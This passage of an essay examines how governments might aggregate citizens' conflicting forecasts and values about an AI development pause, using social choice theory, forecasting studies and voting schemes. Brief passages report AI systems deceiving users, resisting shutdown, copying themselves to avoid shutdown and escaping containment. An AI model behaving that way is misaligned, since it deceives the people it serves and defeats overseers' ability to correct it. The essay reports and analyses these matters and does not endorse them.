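A government that takes an ordinary average of its advisers' probabilities can reach different estimates from the same evidence, depending on whether it averages before or after updating on that evidence. Suppose one adviser puts the chance of some danger at 50 per cent and another at 10 per cent, for an average of 30. A test then gives a result that both consider four times as likely if the danger is real. The advisers' estimates rise to 80 and about 31 per cent, which average about 55. If the government had instead updated the original average of 30, its estimate would be about 63 per cent.

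Dietrich (2021), in *Fully Bayesian Aggregation*, shows that a group can avoid this by combining values in the usual way but beliefs geometrically. On a yes-or-no question, this means averaging the log-odds. In the example, the result is 25 per cent before the test and 57 per cent afterwards, whether the government averages the beliefs before or after updating them on the test result.

Mongin doubts that officials should always follow people's judgment, even when they agree on the probabilities. Suppose an urn holds one white ball for every nine black ones. Two people each draw a ball, look at it in private and put it back. An official asks them whether the total number of white balls drawn is odd or even. Someone who drew a white ball thinks it 90 per cent likely that the other person drew a black one, so she says "odd". If both say "odd", the official can work out that both drew white balls,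 so the total is even. They agree but are both wrong, because neither knows what the other drew. Similarly, two AI companies might each see one worrying test result, dismiss it as a fluke and assure a regulator that their systems are safe. The regulator would learn more by asking for the results.

### When people give a range

Few people could honestly give a single figure for how much a pause would lower the risk of catastrophe. In *Robust Social Decisions*, Danan, Gajdos and colleagues (2016) let each person treat a range of probabilities as plausible. In their example, the French government puts the chance of 4°C of global warming under some European policy at between 10 and 50 per cent, and the British government puts it at between 40 and 60. If European officials want to respect every preference that both governments hold across their whole ranges, they can use only the probabilities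 in both ranges, those between 40 and 50 per cent.

If the French range were 10 to 30 per cent, the two ranges would not overlap, and the officials could follow this rule only by ignoring one of the governments. Danan and colleagues would then have the officials respect a unanimous preference between policies only if both governments value the possible outcomes in the same way. The officials could use any probability from 10 to 60 per cent, including those between the two ranges.

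A stricter rule is to prefer one policy to another only if it is better on every plausible belief. *Robust Social Planning* (2025) describes a version of this "belief-neutral" rule in which the plausible beliefs are those that people hold and all mixtures of them. The rule would not rank a pause against continued development for the parent and his neighbour, because a pause is worth 30 units on his forecast and −5 on hers. But suppose outside audits would take one unit from each of them and lower the risk by 1 percentage point on his forecast and 0.2 points on hers. Audits would then be worth 9 units on his forecast and 1 on hers, so officials could introduce them without deciding who was right. The rule's weakness is that it would no longer support audits if even one person were sure they would achieve nothing.

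People can agree for conflicting reasons even if they accept the same range of probabilities. Kurata and Nakamura (2025), in *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions*, imagine two politicians considering a reform. Both think the chance of an event is between 20 and 80 per cent. If it happens, the reform gives the first politician 30 units and the second loses 70. If it doesn't, the first loses 70 and the second gains 30. Neither will say that the status quo is at least as good as the reform, because the first would expect to gain from the reform if the chance were 80 per cent, and the second would if it were 20 per cent. But the reform is certain to leave them 40 units worse off in total, so their shared reluctance to endorse the status quo is no argument for the reform.

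Ranges also offer only a limited escape from Hylland and Zeckhauser's result, because people usually find some figures in their range more plausible than others. *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?* (Nakamura 2026) shows that, in that case, a planner who follows every unanimous preference must ignore somebody unless there is a probability that everyone considers most plausible. The parent and his neighbour might both admit that a pause could lower the risk by 2 points, but their agreement would not be enough, because neither considers that figure the most plausible.

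### A coalition for a pause

The campaign against AI brings together people who fear for their jobs and people who fear for everyone's lives. The translator from earlier would be 100 units worse off if she lost her job. She thinks a pause would make this 30 percentage points less likely, and she considers talk of catastrophe absurd. The parent trusts the economists who estimate that a pause would reduce her risk of losing her job by only 3 points, but he thinks it would lower the risk of catastrophe by 4 points. He also looks forward to automation, which he hopes will make goods cheaper and working weeks shorter.

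Suppose that both would lose 1,000 units in a catastrophe, and that a pause would cost the translator 10 units in delayed medicines and other benefits. It would cost the parent 10 units if it protected few jobs and 20 if it protected many, because he would have to wait longer for automation. On her own forecasts, the translator expects to gain 20 units from a pause (30 − 10), and on his, the parent expects to gain 30 (40 − 10). They both support it, but whether it would actually benefit them depends on whose forecasts are right:

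| What a pause would really do | Translator | Parent |
|---|---|---|
| Protect many jobs but not affect the risk of catastrophe (her forecasts) | +20 | −20 |
| Protect few jobs but lower the risk by 4 points (his forecasts) | +33 | +30 |
| Protect many jobs and lower the risk by 4 points | +60 | +20 |
| Protect few jobs and not affect the risk | −7 | −10 |

In the last row, the translator is right about catastrophe and the parent is right about jobs, and the pause they both campaigned for leaves both worse off. So their agreement doesn't establish that a pause would be good for either of them. It also isn't evidence for either forecast, since catastrophe would be no more likely if a million translators joined the campaign to protect their jobs.

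Their agreement is still better than the duellists'. Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler propose that a unanimous preference should count if everyone would still have it under some single shared belief, even one that nobody actually holds. No such belief exists for the duel, because each man would need more than a five in six chance of winning, and they cannot both have that. At least two such beliefs exist for the pause, in the second and third rows of the table. The translator would support the pause even more strongly if the parent convinced her about catastrophe.

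Other coalitions would fail this test. Suppose one man supports a pause only because he expects it to stop automation for good, and another only because he expects it to win the public's trust and so speed automation up. They expect opposite results, so one of them will be disappointed.

If officials combine the translator's and the parent's beliefs separately from their values, whether a pause benefits either of them depends on how much weight each forecast gets. If officials take the midpoint of the two forecasts on each question, a pause is worth 26.5 units to the translator and 5 to the parent. But if they give 90 per cent of the weight to the lower forecast on each question, it is worth −0.3 to the translator and −7 to the parent.

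A government may still have good reason to adopt the pause because supporters of the pause won the vote. Mongin distinguishes the Pareto principle from the democratic idea that political decisions should come from the people. Voters can legitimately elect a president even if some of them preferred someone else and voted for her tactically. Officials could likewise carry out a pause because people had voted for it, without claiming that such a broad coalition must be right.

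They would also need to know why people had voted for the pause, because its supporters would want different things once it began. If new tests showed that advanced systems were safe, the parent would want the pause to end, but the translator would not. If the government guaranteed the translator's income, she might lose interest in the pause, while the parent would want it as much as ever.

### No agreed probability

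If Happyville's director overrules the residents, he can rely on the answer that ten excellent assessors have all given him. Officials who set aside the parent's forecast have no agreed figure to use instead, and some leading AI researchers will think whichever one they choose is badly wrong.

A government can't avoid the choice by doing nothing, because development continues in the meantime. Under the parent's and the neighbour's values, letting it continue is the better policy only if a pause would lower the risk by less than one percentage point. A government that applies those values and lets development continue is therefore siding with the neighbour, even if no minister has ever named a figure.

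Under Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler's theorem, officials should average people's beliefs, but the theorem doesn't specify how much weight each person's should get. If officials weighted every citizen equally, a few extreme forecasts could decide the result. They could instead give most of the weight to experts. A legislature could leave the decision to an expert panel, but so many AI researchers have published their estimates that whoever appointed the panel would have a good idea of its answer before it met.

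## How far the AI risk dispute is about facts

So far the parent and his neighbour have shared the same values and disagreed only about what a pause would do. Real campaigners and sceptics may also disagree about what matters. If they do, better forecasts will not end the dispute, and some of the intensity that looks belief-driven is driven by values.

### Four questions of fact

The parent's 4 percentage points combine his answers to four questions. He has to judge how likely AI is to surpass the best human experts before his children grow old, how likely training is to give such a system goals that endanger people, and how likely people are to fail to correct the problem in time. Even if he were sure that a catastrophe was coming, he would still have to ask whether a pause would prevent it. That depends on whether rival companies and countries would observe the pause, and whether researchers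 would use the time well. These invented figures would produce the forecasts he and his neighbour hold:

| Question | Parent | Neighbour |
|---|---|---|
| Will AI surpass the best experts in the children's lifetimes? | 92% | 40% |
| If so, will it have dangerous goals? | 80% | 20% |
| If so, will people fail to correct it in time? | 75% | 25% |
| Chance of catastrophe (the three multiplied) | 55% | 2% |
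| If a catastrophe is coming, would a pause prevent it? | 7% | 25% |
| Cut in the risk from a pause | about 4 points | half a point |

The parent has less faith in a pause than his neighbour does. If he had as much, he would expect it to lower the risk by nearly 14 points and would favour it by 128 units instead of 30.

A person can switch sides by changing their mind on just one question. If the neighbour adopted only the parent's view of timing, she would expect a pause to lower the risk by 1.15 points and would narrowly support it. If the parent adopted only the neighbour's view of the system's goals, he would expect a pause to lower the risk by just under 1 point and would narrowly oppose it.

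### Four questions of value

Two people who agreed on every figure in the table could still disagree about a pause. One reason is that they may value AI's benefits differently. How many diseases AI will cure is a question of fact, but how much a cure is worth compared with a small reduction in extinction risk is a question of values. The neighbour values the benefits she would lose in a pause at 10 units. If she valued them at 4, she would support a pause without changing her forecast.

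The weight given to future people can matter far more, as it does for the longtermist, who values the loss at 1,000,000 units instead of 1,000.

People also have different attitudes to risk. Under the formula for intensity, a one in 200 chance of avoiding a loss of 1,000 units is worth 5 units. Some decision theorists think a cautious person may reasonably give the worst outcomes more weight than that. If the neighbour valued the same chance at 15 units, she would favour a pause by 5 units without changing her forecast or her view of how bad extinction would be.

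Finally, someone has to bear the burden of proof when the evidence is poor. The maker of a new drug must show that it is safe before selling it, while a publisher can sell a new novel until somebody shows that it breaks the law. People who see advanced AI as more like the drug will want developers to prove it is safe, while those who see it as more like the novel will want critics to prove it is dangerous.

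### What podcast guests disagree about

Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2025), in *Why They Disagree*, used AI models to identify the questions that divide optimists and pessimists about AI risk. They analysed interviews from the Lex Fridman podcast, whose guests include many prominent AI researchers. The models broke each guest's argument into premises, including unstated ones, and identified contradictions between optimists and pessimists. The models then picked out the root disagreements, those that would remain even if the two guests being compared settled everything else.

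In about 7,500 pairs of opposing arguments about existential risk, about 85 per cent of the root disagreements were factual, if forecasts are counted as factual. Causes and effects accounted for 40 per cent, forecasts for 26 per cent and present facts for 19 per cent. Another 11 per cent were about values and 4 per cent were about definitions. LeCun and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, for example, both treat extinction as unacceptable. They disagree about whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up, and whether well-behaved AI systems could contain a failure.

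The debate about jobs was even more factual, with under 7 per cent of root disagreements about values. Values played a larger part in arguments about AI companions. The podcaster and neuroscientist Andrew Huberman questioned whether a chatbot offered a kind of connection worth having, though he did not dispute that it could make people less lonely.

These figures probably understate the role of values in policy disagreements. Most arguments about how dangerous AI is will naturally be about facts, because the question is factual. But when Koçak and colleagues compared the views of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and the investor Ray Dalio on whether job losses called for urgent action, two of the four root disagreements were about values. Podcast guests are also a narrow group, and people who think extinction would be no great loss may rarely say so in public.

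### Eight weeks of argument

If the dispute is mainly factual, informed people who argue for long enough might be expected to agree. In April and May 2023, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues tested this by bringing together 11 sceptics and 11 people concerned about AI (*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, 2024). The sceptics were nine superforecasters, who have outstanding records in forecasting tournaments, and two experts in fields related to the risks. Most of the concerned group were AI safety researchers or generalists who knew the subject well. The organisers recruited this group partly through staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded the study.

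Over eight weeks the participants read each other's arguments, debated online and held video calls in which they had to summarise their opponents' views. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant 31. They forecast the chance that by 2100 AI would cause human extinction or a collapse from which civilisation would not recover. They also answered related questions, with these median results:

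| Forecast | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI kills more than 60% of people within five years, before 2100 | 1% | 32% |
| By 2100, AI exceeds human cognitive performance in over 95% of economically relevant fields | 90% | 88% |
| Year AI displaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |
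| At least one of several very bad outcomes in the next 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |

The gap narrowed only slightly, and not all of that was due to the debate. Six people in the concerned group lowered their estimates, three of them because policymakers and the public had begun to take AI risk seriously after OpenAI released GPT-4. Misunderstanding doesn't explain the remaining gap well, since the groups could summarise each other's arguments accurately.

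The two sides nearly agreed on how likely very capable AI was by 2100. They disagreed about how soon it would far exceed humans in every relevant way, how often such systems would develop deadly goals, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. Much the same questions divide the parent from his neighbour.

Rosenberg and colleagues also asked the participants to find questions that would be resolved by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds. One of the best was whether independent testers would find an AI that could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. But for a typical pair of opponents, learning the answer would narrow a gap of 22.7 percentage points by an expected 1.2 points only.

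The two groups reached their forecasts through different habits of thought. The sceptics started by assuming that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted arguments with many steps. The concerned group started from the fact that many large animals died out after humans arrived, and was more willing to follow a long theoretical argument. These habits are ways of judging what is true, not values, but new facts about AI may do little to change them.

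Several sceptics found even their own low estimates worrying. One wrote that a 1 per cent chance of AI killing 60 per cent of humanity called for the same policy response as a 25 per cent chance. This suggests that at least some sceptics cared as much about survival as their opponents did. But the study did not measure participants' values, and both groups were small and chosen because they disagreed.

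### How the earlier forecasts fared

The study followed a larger tournament in 2022, in which 169 experts and superforecasters predicted threats to humanity. *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, by the organisers at the Forecasting Research Institute, reports that the outcomes of 38 of the tournament's 172 questions were known by September 2025, and that both groups had underestimated AI progress. In July 2025 AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils. Superforecasters had given that a 2.3 per cent chance by then, and experts 8.6 per cent. Across four measures of AI progress, superforecasters had given the actual results an average probability of 9.7 per cent, and experts 24.6 per cent.

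AI experts had also thought catastrophe more likely than superforecasters had, with a median estimate of 12 per cent against about 2 per cent. The experts' better predictions of AI progress are some reason to trust them on timing, but a weaker reason to trust them on whether AI will have dangerous goals, which mathematics contests don't test. When the Forecasting Research Institute compared accuracy on all the resolved questions, which also covered subjects such as energy and weapons, superforecasters and experts did about equally well. Individuals' accuracy was almost uncorrelated with their estimates of long-term risk. The next questions will resolve in 2030, too late to inform a decision in 2026 on whether to pause.

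### Surveys of researchers

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI researchers and engineers and found two clusters of beliefs. People in one saw AI as a tool that its makers could control, and those in the other saw it as an agent that might escape control. Respondents rated their agreement, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5, with the statement that we can always just turn off AIs that behave badly. The average was 3.4 among people who wanted highly capable AI soon and 1.8 among those who never wanted it.

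Beliefs about the off switch may explain what people want, or people who want powerful AI may find it easy to believe in an off switch. Field found that the least concerned participants were the least familiar with safety research, and suggests that unfamiliarity causes some of the scepticism. It can't explain all of it, since the sceptics in Rosenberg's study stayed sceptical after about 80 hours of work. Field also asked each participant to read one of four short passages, two of which were about the dangers of advanced AI, but the passages had no clear effect on their views. Only about one in ten of the people invited took part in Field's survey.

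More than three-quarters of Field's respondents agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. That seems hard to reconcile with *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026), which asked 4,260 AI researchers what one thing about AI worried them most. Only 3 per cent named existential risk. Malicious use, misuse, misinformation and job losses all ranked higher, and 87 per cent thought AI's benefits outweighed or balanced its risks.

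The two results are compatible. A researcher may worry most about one harm and still think it important to guard against another. One who puts extinction at 5 per cent might name misinformation because it is already happening, or because extinction seems too remote to worry about. O'Donovan and colleagues object that surveys asking for probabilities hide how uncertain and varied researchers' opinions are. But a question about the greatest worry combines how likely people think a harm is, how bad it would be and how soon they expect it, so it can't separate beliefs from values. The researchers answered in June and July 2024, before the advances of 2026.

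Answers from the public can be equally hard to classify. In 2023 the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) published a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* reports that 36 per cent of those who disagreed said other problems mattered more. Many of them based this answer, which sounds like a value judgement, on a forecast that climate change or war was more likely or closer. Another 23 per cent said that AI would not cause extinction, and 22 per cent said that it was not yet a threat.

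### Forecasts that moved in 2026

Forecasts of when AI will surpass experts have shifted in response to evidence, sometimes to later dates and sometimes to earlier ones. The AI Futures Project, a research group that Kokotajlo helps to run, published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research in 2027. In February 2026, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo 2026) found that measurable progress had been only about 65 per cent as fast as the scenario predicted, which pointed to a later date. By April the group had moved to earlier dates, and Kokotajlo had brought forward his median date for AI that could replace a company's human programmers from late 2029 to mid-2028 (AI Futures Project, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026).

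The largest change came in November, after METR, which tests AI systems, had spent three months inside Anthropic. METR estimated that the company was making progress about twice as fast as it had historically, and guessed that AI caused about 80 per cent of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated that AI alone had made progress 1.7 times as fast. Less than three months earlier, they had put the probability of such a large effect by November below 4 per cent, even in their most aggressive forecast.

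Everyone who wrote the update now thinks that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down, and they called for an urgent pause or substantial slowdown. Kokotajlo, who had expected such AI soonest, had previously given it only an even chance of arriving before 2029. The group's earlier model failed, which is a reason to be wary of its replacement, but several simpler methods also gave dates between mid-2027 and mid-2028.

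The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel also changed his mind that month. Earlier in the year he would have said that superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) expects AI to match the best human experts in every field by 2030. He cites METR's report and the speed of progress in mathematics. In 2023 models could not reliably add four-digit numbers, and in autumn 2026 an AI took 88 hours to solve one of the Millennium Prize problems, which are among the most famous in mathematics.

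The same evidence has persuaded other people less. *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) brought together Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind. Erdil gives about a 20 per cent chance that an explosive acceleration of AI research will produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, while Kokotajlo puts the chance above 50 per cent. Erdil expects full automation around 2040. They disagree mainly about whether AI could keep speeding up AI research without much more computing power or data, but also about the way powerful AIs would treat people and how reassuring it is that today's systems mostly seem nice. Erdil thinks it is too early to pause, but both think the world needs a plan.

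Personal experience also affects these judgements. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), Patel answers a reader who uses AI at work every day and says he sees nothing like the progress Patel describes. The reader and METR may both be right, because AI can speed up research at Anthropic without yet doing much for an ordinary office.

Some sceptics may not be revising their beliefs when they once said they would. Aaronson (2026), in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, recalls that 20 years ago even sceptical computer scientists would have said it was time to panic if AI agents escaped containment and solved Millennium problems. He writes that both have now happened, and complains that people keep replacing one test with another. The complaint is fair when aimed at anyone who named those tests and now ignores the results. But a warning sign may justify only a small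 revision. By Rosenberg and colleagues' calculations, even the answer to an unusually informative question might raise a sceptic's estimate of the risk only from 1 per cent to 3.4 per cent. An honest sceptic could make that change and still look stubborn to a campaigner.

### Why the central claim is hard to test

Nobody can check a forecast of AI catastrophe against earlier cases, because there are none. Data on deaths that AI has already caused would not help much either. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, titotal points out that a trend in such deaths would describe current systems, while the fear concerns much more powerful ones. Only the catastrophe itself would be conclusive, and by then nobody could act on the result.

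Years without a catastrophe are only weak evidence of safety. Suppose a woman thinks the annual risk of an AI catastrophe is equally likely to be 5 per cent or 0.1 per cent. The chance of ten years without a catastrophe would be about 60 per cent in the first case and 99 per cent in the second. After ten such years, she should still think there is a 38 per cent chance that the annual risk is 5 per cent.

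The four factual questions differ in how far they can be tested. Researchers can measure how quickly AI is catching up with experts, which is why forecasts of timing moved so much in 2026. They can also check whether current models deceive their users or resist being switched off, but campaigners and sceptics disagree about whether the results will hold for much more capable systems, which may recognise a test. It is harder still to test safely whether people could recover from losing control of such a system. A short pause would give some evidence of whether companies and countries would observe a longer one, but governments would have to agree to the short one first.

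Some forecasts are more useful than a bare probability of catastrophe because they state the conditions they assume. According to Mowshowitz's (2026) summary in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano puts the chance of a disastrous end at 50 per cent if companies press ahead as fast as they can. An official weighing a pause would still need his estimate of the risk with one.

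### Numbers too weak for policy

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think governments should not rely on such figures. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they argue that AI extinction has neither a suitable record, like the past accidents insurers use to estimate the chance of a car accident, nor a well-tested theory, like the physics astronomers use to calculate the path of a known asteroid. In their view, the published probabilities are therefore guesses whose precision makes them look like measurements. They accept that concrete evidence might come too late, but point out that governments must set priorities and don't spend much time worrying about alien invasion.

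They oppose restricting AI development because they think restrictions would likely increase existential risk. They recommend policies that suit a wide range of risk estimates and would do more good than harm even if the risk were negligible. Independent audits might qualify if they also caught fraud and security flaws.

Aryeh Englander, a reader of AI Snake Oil, the newsletter that published the essay, replied in a comment that if nobody can estimate the risk reliably, nobody can be confident that restrictions would increase it. Englander did not think this proved that governments should restrict AI. But letting development continue also relies on a forecast of what a pause would achieve.

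Narayanan and Kapoor's recommendation depends on a value judgment about who should bear the burden of proof, as well as on the quality of the evidence. A pause whose only benefit was preventing catastrophe would always fail their test, because it would do no good if the risk were negligible. A government could equally well adopt the opposite test and allow only those kinds of development that would be acceptable even if the risk were high. Poor evidence doesn't determine which test to choose, so people who agree that the numbers are unreliable can still disagree about a pause because of their values.

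Other writers would keep the probabilities but not rely on them alone. In *a case for nuanced risk assessment*, an online reply to the essay, a product manager at the forecasting site Metaculus argues that probabilities make forecasters accountable, because others can track who is usually right. So far the 2022 tournament offers little support for using short-term accuracy to choose between estimates of extinction risk. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, grants that experts' guesses may be the best evidence available but urges officials to also use other tools for handling uncertainty.

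### How much comes from values

Differences in belief are large enough to explain most of the difference in intensity between people with ordinary values. At the end of Rosenberg's study, the median concerned participant thought catastrophe more than 150 times as likely as the median sceptic did. Suppose both think a pause would remove a tenth of the risk, and both have the neighbour's utilities. The concerned participant would expect a pause to lower the risk by 2 percentage points and would favour the pause by 10 units. The sceptic, who differs only in their forecast, would expect a cut of 0.012 points and would oppose the pause by nearly 10 units.

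A difference in values would have to be enormous to have the same effect. Someone who accepted the sceptic's forecast would favour a pause only if they counted extinction as a loss of more than 83,000 units instead of 1,000. Few people who worry mainly about their own families would put the loss that high. A longtermist who put it at 1,000,000 would favour a pause by 110 units while agreeing with the sceptic about every fact. Rosenberg and colleagues recruited many of the concerned participants through the effective altruism movement, where longtermism is common. Values may therefore have contributed to how strongly some of them felt, although the study recorded only their forecasts.

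The podcast interviews suggest that the dispute comes mostly from different beliefs rather than different values, at least among people who argue about AI in public. Patel's change of mind also supports this, since he describes new evidence and doesn't mention any change in what he cares about. Values probably matter more when policies require greater sacrifices. A sceptic who thinks a 1 per cent risk is far too high may gladly accept audits, but whether she would also give up years of medical progress depends on how much she values that progress.

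## How lobbying, vote trading and deliberation treat the two kinds

Everyone gets one vote in national elections, but people who care more still have more influence because they are more likely to vote, join pressure groups and give money. Legislators who care strongly about one bill can also trade their votes on other bills for support on that one. In *Intense Preferences, Strong Beliefs and Democratic Decision-Making*, Jones asks how far such processes can be criticized for failing to distinguish intense wants from strong beliefs.

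### Turnout and single-issue voters

People with intense views turn out at unusually high rates in referendums and party primaries. Shapiro (2017), in *Collusion in Restraint of Democracy*, gives the example of Britain's 2016 referendum on the European Union. A majority of those who voted chose to leave, although polls suggested that the median British voter wanted to stay.

Single-issue voters can influence a candidate even when few people agree with them. Suppose 60 per cent of voters mildly oppose a pause in AI development, but none of them would change their vote over it. Another 5 per cent will vote for any candidate who supports a pause. A candidate who supports it may gain up to 5 per cent of the vote and lose nothing. She needs to know how these people will vote, but not whether they are illustrators who have lost work or parents who expect AI to kill their children.

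### Lobbying and protest

Lobbying depends on money as well as intensity. Shapiro points out that the billionaires Charles and David Koch could do far more about their dislike of regulation than an ordinary voter who disliked it just as much.

The AI industry has much more access to government than its critics do. *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?*, by lgonza, counts at least 530 AI-related meetings between British ministers and the industry or its supporters from late 2024 to the end of 2025. ControlAI, a campaign group that wants governments to prohibit superintelligence, had about one. At the department responsible for technology, industry voices outnumbered all others by almost nine to one. The figures come from government disclosures, though lgonza belongs to a group that works with ControlAI. In the United States, Meta, OpenAI, Alphabet and Amazon together employed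 299 federal lobbyists in 2024, according to a count García Martínez cites in *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*.

Some of these companies have a great deal at stake, and a minister can check what a new rule would cost them. But the number of lobbying meetings mostly shows what a company can afford. Joining a protest march takes less money than lobbying, so the size of a march is a better sign of how many people care. But a minister can't tell by looking at a march which people have lost income and which are acting on a forecast.

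Lobbying can also inform people. A minister can check a safety test that a lobbyist brings, whoever pays the lobbyist's salary, but a mention of next year's donations gives the minister nothing to check.

### Vote trading

Legislators trade votes when each supports a bill the other cares about more. Parisi (1998), in *Votes and Outcomes*, argues that when people bargain with their single votes in this way, the strength of their preferences can affect decisions.

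Suppose Adams represents many illustrators and wants a fund to compensate them. Baker shares the parent's fears and wants outside audits of AI companies. Clark opposes both bills. Adams and Clark both think that Baker's forecast is wrong and that audits would be a waste of money. With invented figures, the bills would have these effects on the people each legislator represents:

| Bill | Adams | Baker | Clark | Total |
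|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compensation fund | +5 | −2 | −2 | +1 |
| Audits, if Baker's forecast is right | +5 | +5 | +5 | +15 |
| Audits, if Baker's forecast is wrong | −2 | −2 | −2 | −6 |

Without a trade, each bill loses by two votes to one. If Adams and Baker agree to support each other's bills, both bills pass, and Adams and Baker each expect to be 3 units better off. The trade lets a fund pass that does more good than harm, as Parisi would hope. Whether the audit bill is also good depends entirely on Baker's forecast. Adams never had to assess that forecast, because Baker could win Adams's vote without persuading Adams that AI was dangerous.

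Vote trades can do more harm than good even when everybody agrees on the facts. This would happen if Clark's voters lost 4 units from the fund instead of 2. Adams and Baker would still make the same trade, because neither bears that loss. Casella and Macé (2020), in *Does Vote Trading Improve Welfare?*, conclude that vote trading and markets for votes are typically inefficient. They find more promise in letting each voter distribute her own votes across several decisions.

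Brighouse and Fleurbaey think the principle that power should be proportional to stakes can support vote trading, because trading helps minorities who would otherwise suffer large losses. That is a reason to let Adams trade for the fund. It does not apply to Baker's bill, because Baker's voters have no more at stake in a catastrophe than Clark's.

Shapiro rejects making decisions depend on intensity, because he thinks democracy exists to manage power, not to maximise welfare. After the American Civil War, the federal government gave up protecting the rights of freed slaves in the South. Shapiro argues that if intensity should prevail, this was right as long as Southern whites opposed that protection more fiercely than most voters supported it. He also mentions the neoconservatives whose strong wish to invade Iraq in 2003 prevailed over a larger number of less fervent sceptics. Iraq is the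 closer parallel to the parent's case, since the public argument for war relied heavily on weapons that turned out not to exist.

### Quadratic voting

Quadratic voting lets people use credits to cast extra votes on the questions they care about, but each additional vote on a question takes more credits than the last. Casting *v* votes takes *v*² credits, so the first vote takes 1 credit, the second takes 3 more and the third takes 5 more. *Who Cares?* (Cavaillé, Chen and Van der Straeten, 2022) describes a survey in which people had 100 credits to use on ten proposals. Casting ten votes on one proposal left no credits for the other nine.

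Because the price in credits is the square of the number of votes, a voter buys votes in proportion to how much she cares. Suppose winning is worth *u* to her, and she thinks each vote raises her chance of winning by a small amount *k*. Each vote is then worth *ku* to her. She keeps buying until the next vote would cost more than that, at about *v* = *ku*/2 votes if she values a credit at one unit. If she cared twice as much, she would buy twice as many. With a flat price, the tenth vote would cost no more than the first, and she would do best to spend all her credits on a single question.

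If everyone has the same number of credits, the scheme measures how much a person cares about one question compared with the others on the ballot. Suppose the illustrator, the parent and his neighbour each have 100 credits to spend on a pause and a housing measure, and can buy fractions of a vote. They all care about housing by 40 units. They would get the most from their credits by voting like this:

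| Person | Strength of preference on the pause | Votes on the pause | Votes on housing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illustrator | 30 | 6 for | 8 |
| Parent | 30 | 6 for | 8 |
| Neighbour | 5 | 1.2 against | 9.9 |

The parent casts nearly five times as many votes on the pause as his neighbour, although it affects them equally. If he came to accept her forecast, he would cast 1.2 votes against the pause, as she does. *Voting Squared* proposes quadratic voting for democratic politics and argues that majority rule fails to give proportional weight to people whose interests are stronger. But under quadratic voting, people can only buy votes according to what they believe their interests are.

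In the town where 20 of 100 people think like the parent and the rest like the neighbour, the 20 would cast 120 votes for the pause and the 80 would cast about 99 against it. The pause would win, as it does if officials add up intensities. But the budget limits the influence of people with extreme forecasts. The man who thought a pause would lower the risk by 51 percentage points could outweigh 99 neighbours when officials added up intensities. With 100 credits he can cast at most ten votes, while the 99 neighbours would cast 123.

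The budget also discourages people from pretending to care, because anyone who spends credits on AI to please his party has fewer left for issues like housing. Cavaillé and colleagues compared answers given in credits with answers on an ordinary scale from strong support to strong opposition. They also gave people chances to act on their views, for instance by donating money or writing to a senator. On three of six measures of behavior, credits were clearly better at distinguishing people who cared a lot from those who cared a little. Credits also gave some indication of who would personally benefit from a policy, which the ordinary scale hardly did.

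This is encouraging for the illustrator because it suggests that people with a lot at stake will spend more credits. But people who sincerely overestimate their stake will spend more too.

The economist Glen Weyl has a possible answer to Jones in *The Robustness of Quadratic Voting* (2015). He considers voters who want the same thing but have different information. With one vote each, someone who has seen overwhelming evidence has no more influence than someone who has seen only a hint. Under quadratic voting, the better-informed voter could buy more votes, and Weyl expects the group to make better decisions as a result, though he has not worked out the details. If the parent knew something his neighbour did not, his six votes might therefore improve the result.

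The answer works only if people buy votes in proportion to how good their evidence is. Weyl also studies voters who misjudge how likely their votes are to change the result, and finds that quadratic voting often still does better than giving each person one vote. In that model, the errors are unrelated to which side a voter is on. But if the parent has made an error about AI, that error is why he is on his side, and others who made the same error would be on that side too.

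In the version Weyl studies, people buy votes with real money, so a shareholder could buy far more votes than an illustrator who cared just as much, and a billionaire who cared only a little could outvote them both. Giving everyone the same number of credits to spend on votes avoids this problem.

### The test in California

Storable votes are simpler. In the version Casella and Gelman (2008) describe, each voter gets one regular vote on every proposal and a single bonus vote to add to any one of them. An intense minority can win if its members all use their bonus votes on the same proposal and the majority use theirs on others. For example, 40 people casting two votes each defeat 60 people casting one each.

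Casella and Sanchez tested both schemes on four propositions prepared for California's ballot in 2016. The propositions concerned bilingual classes in state schools, immigration checks by the police, the time teachers must work before getting tenure, and public votes on large infrastructure projects. Respondents first said how they would vote, then divided 100 points among the propositions to show how important each was to them. About half then used storable votes. The others used a simplified form of quadratic voting, in which they could cast four votes worth 1 each, three worth 1.2 each, two worth 1.5 each, or one worth 2. Concentrating votes therefore reduced their total weight from 4 to as little as 2.

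People concentrated their votes more than the theory recommends. Forty per cent chose the single heavy vote, when only 24 per cent should have done so given the points they had assigned. With storable votes, 74 per cent put the bonus vote on the proposition they rated most important.

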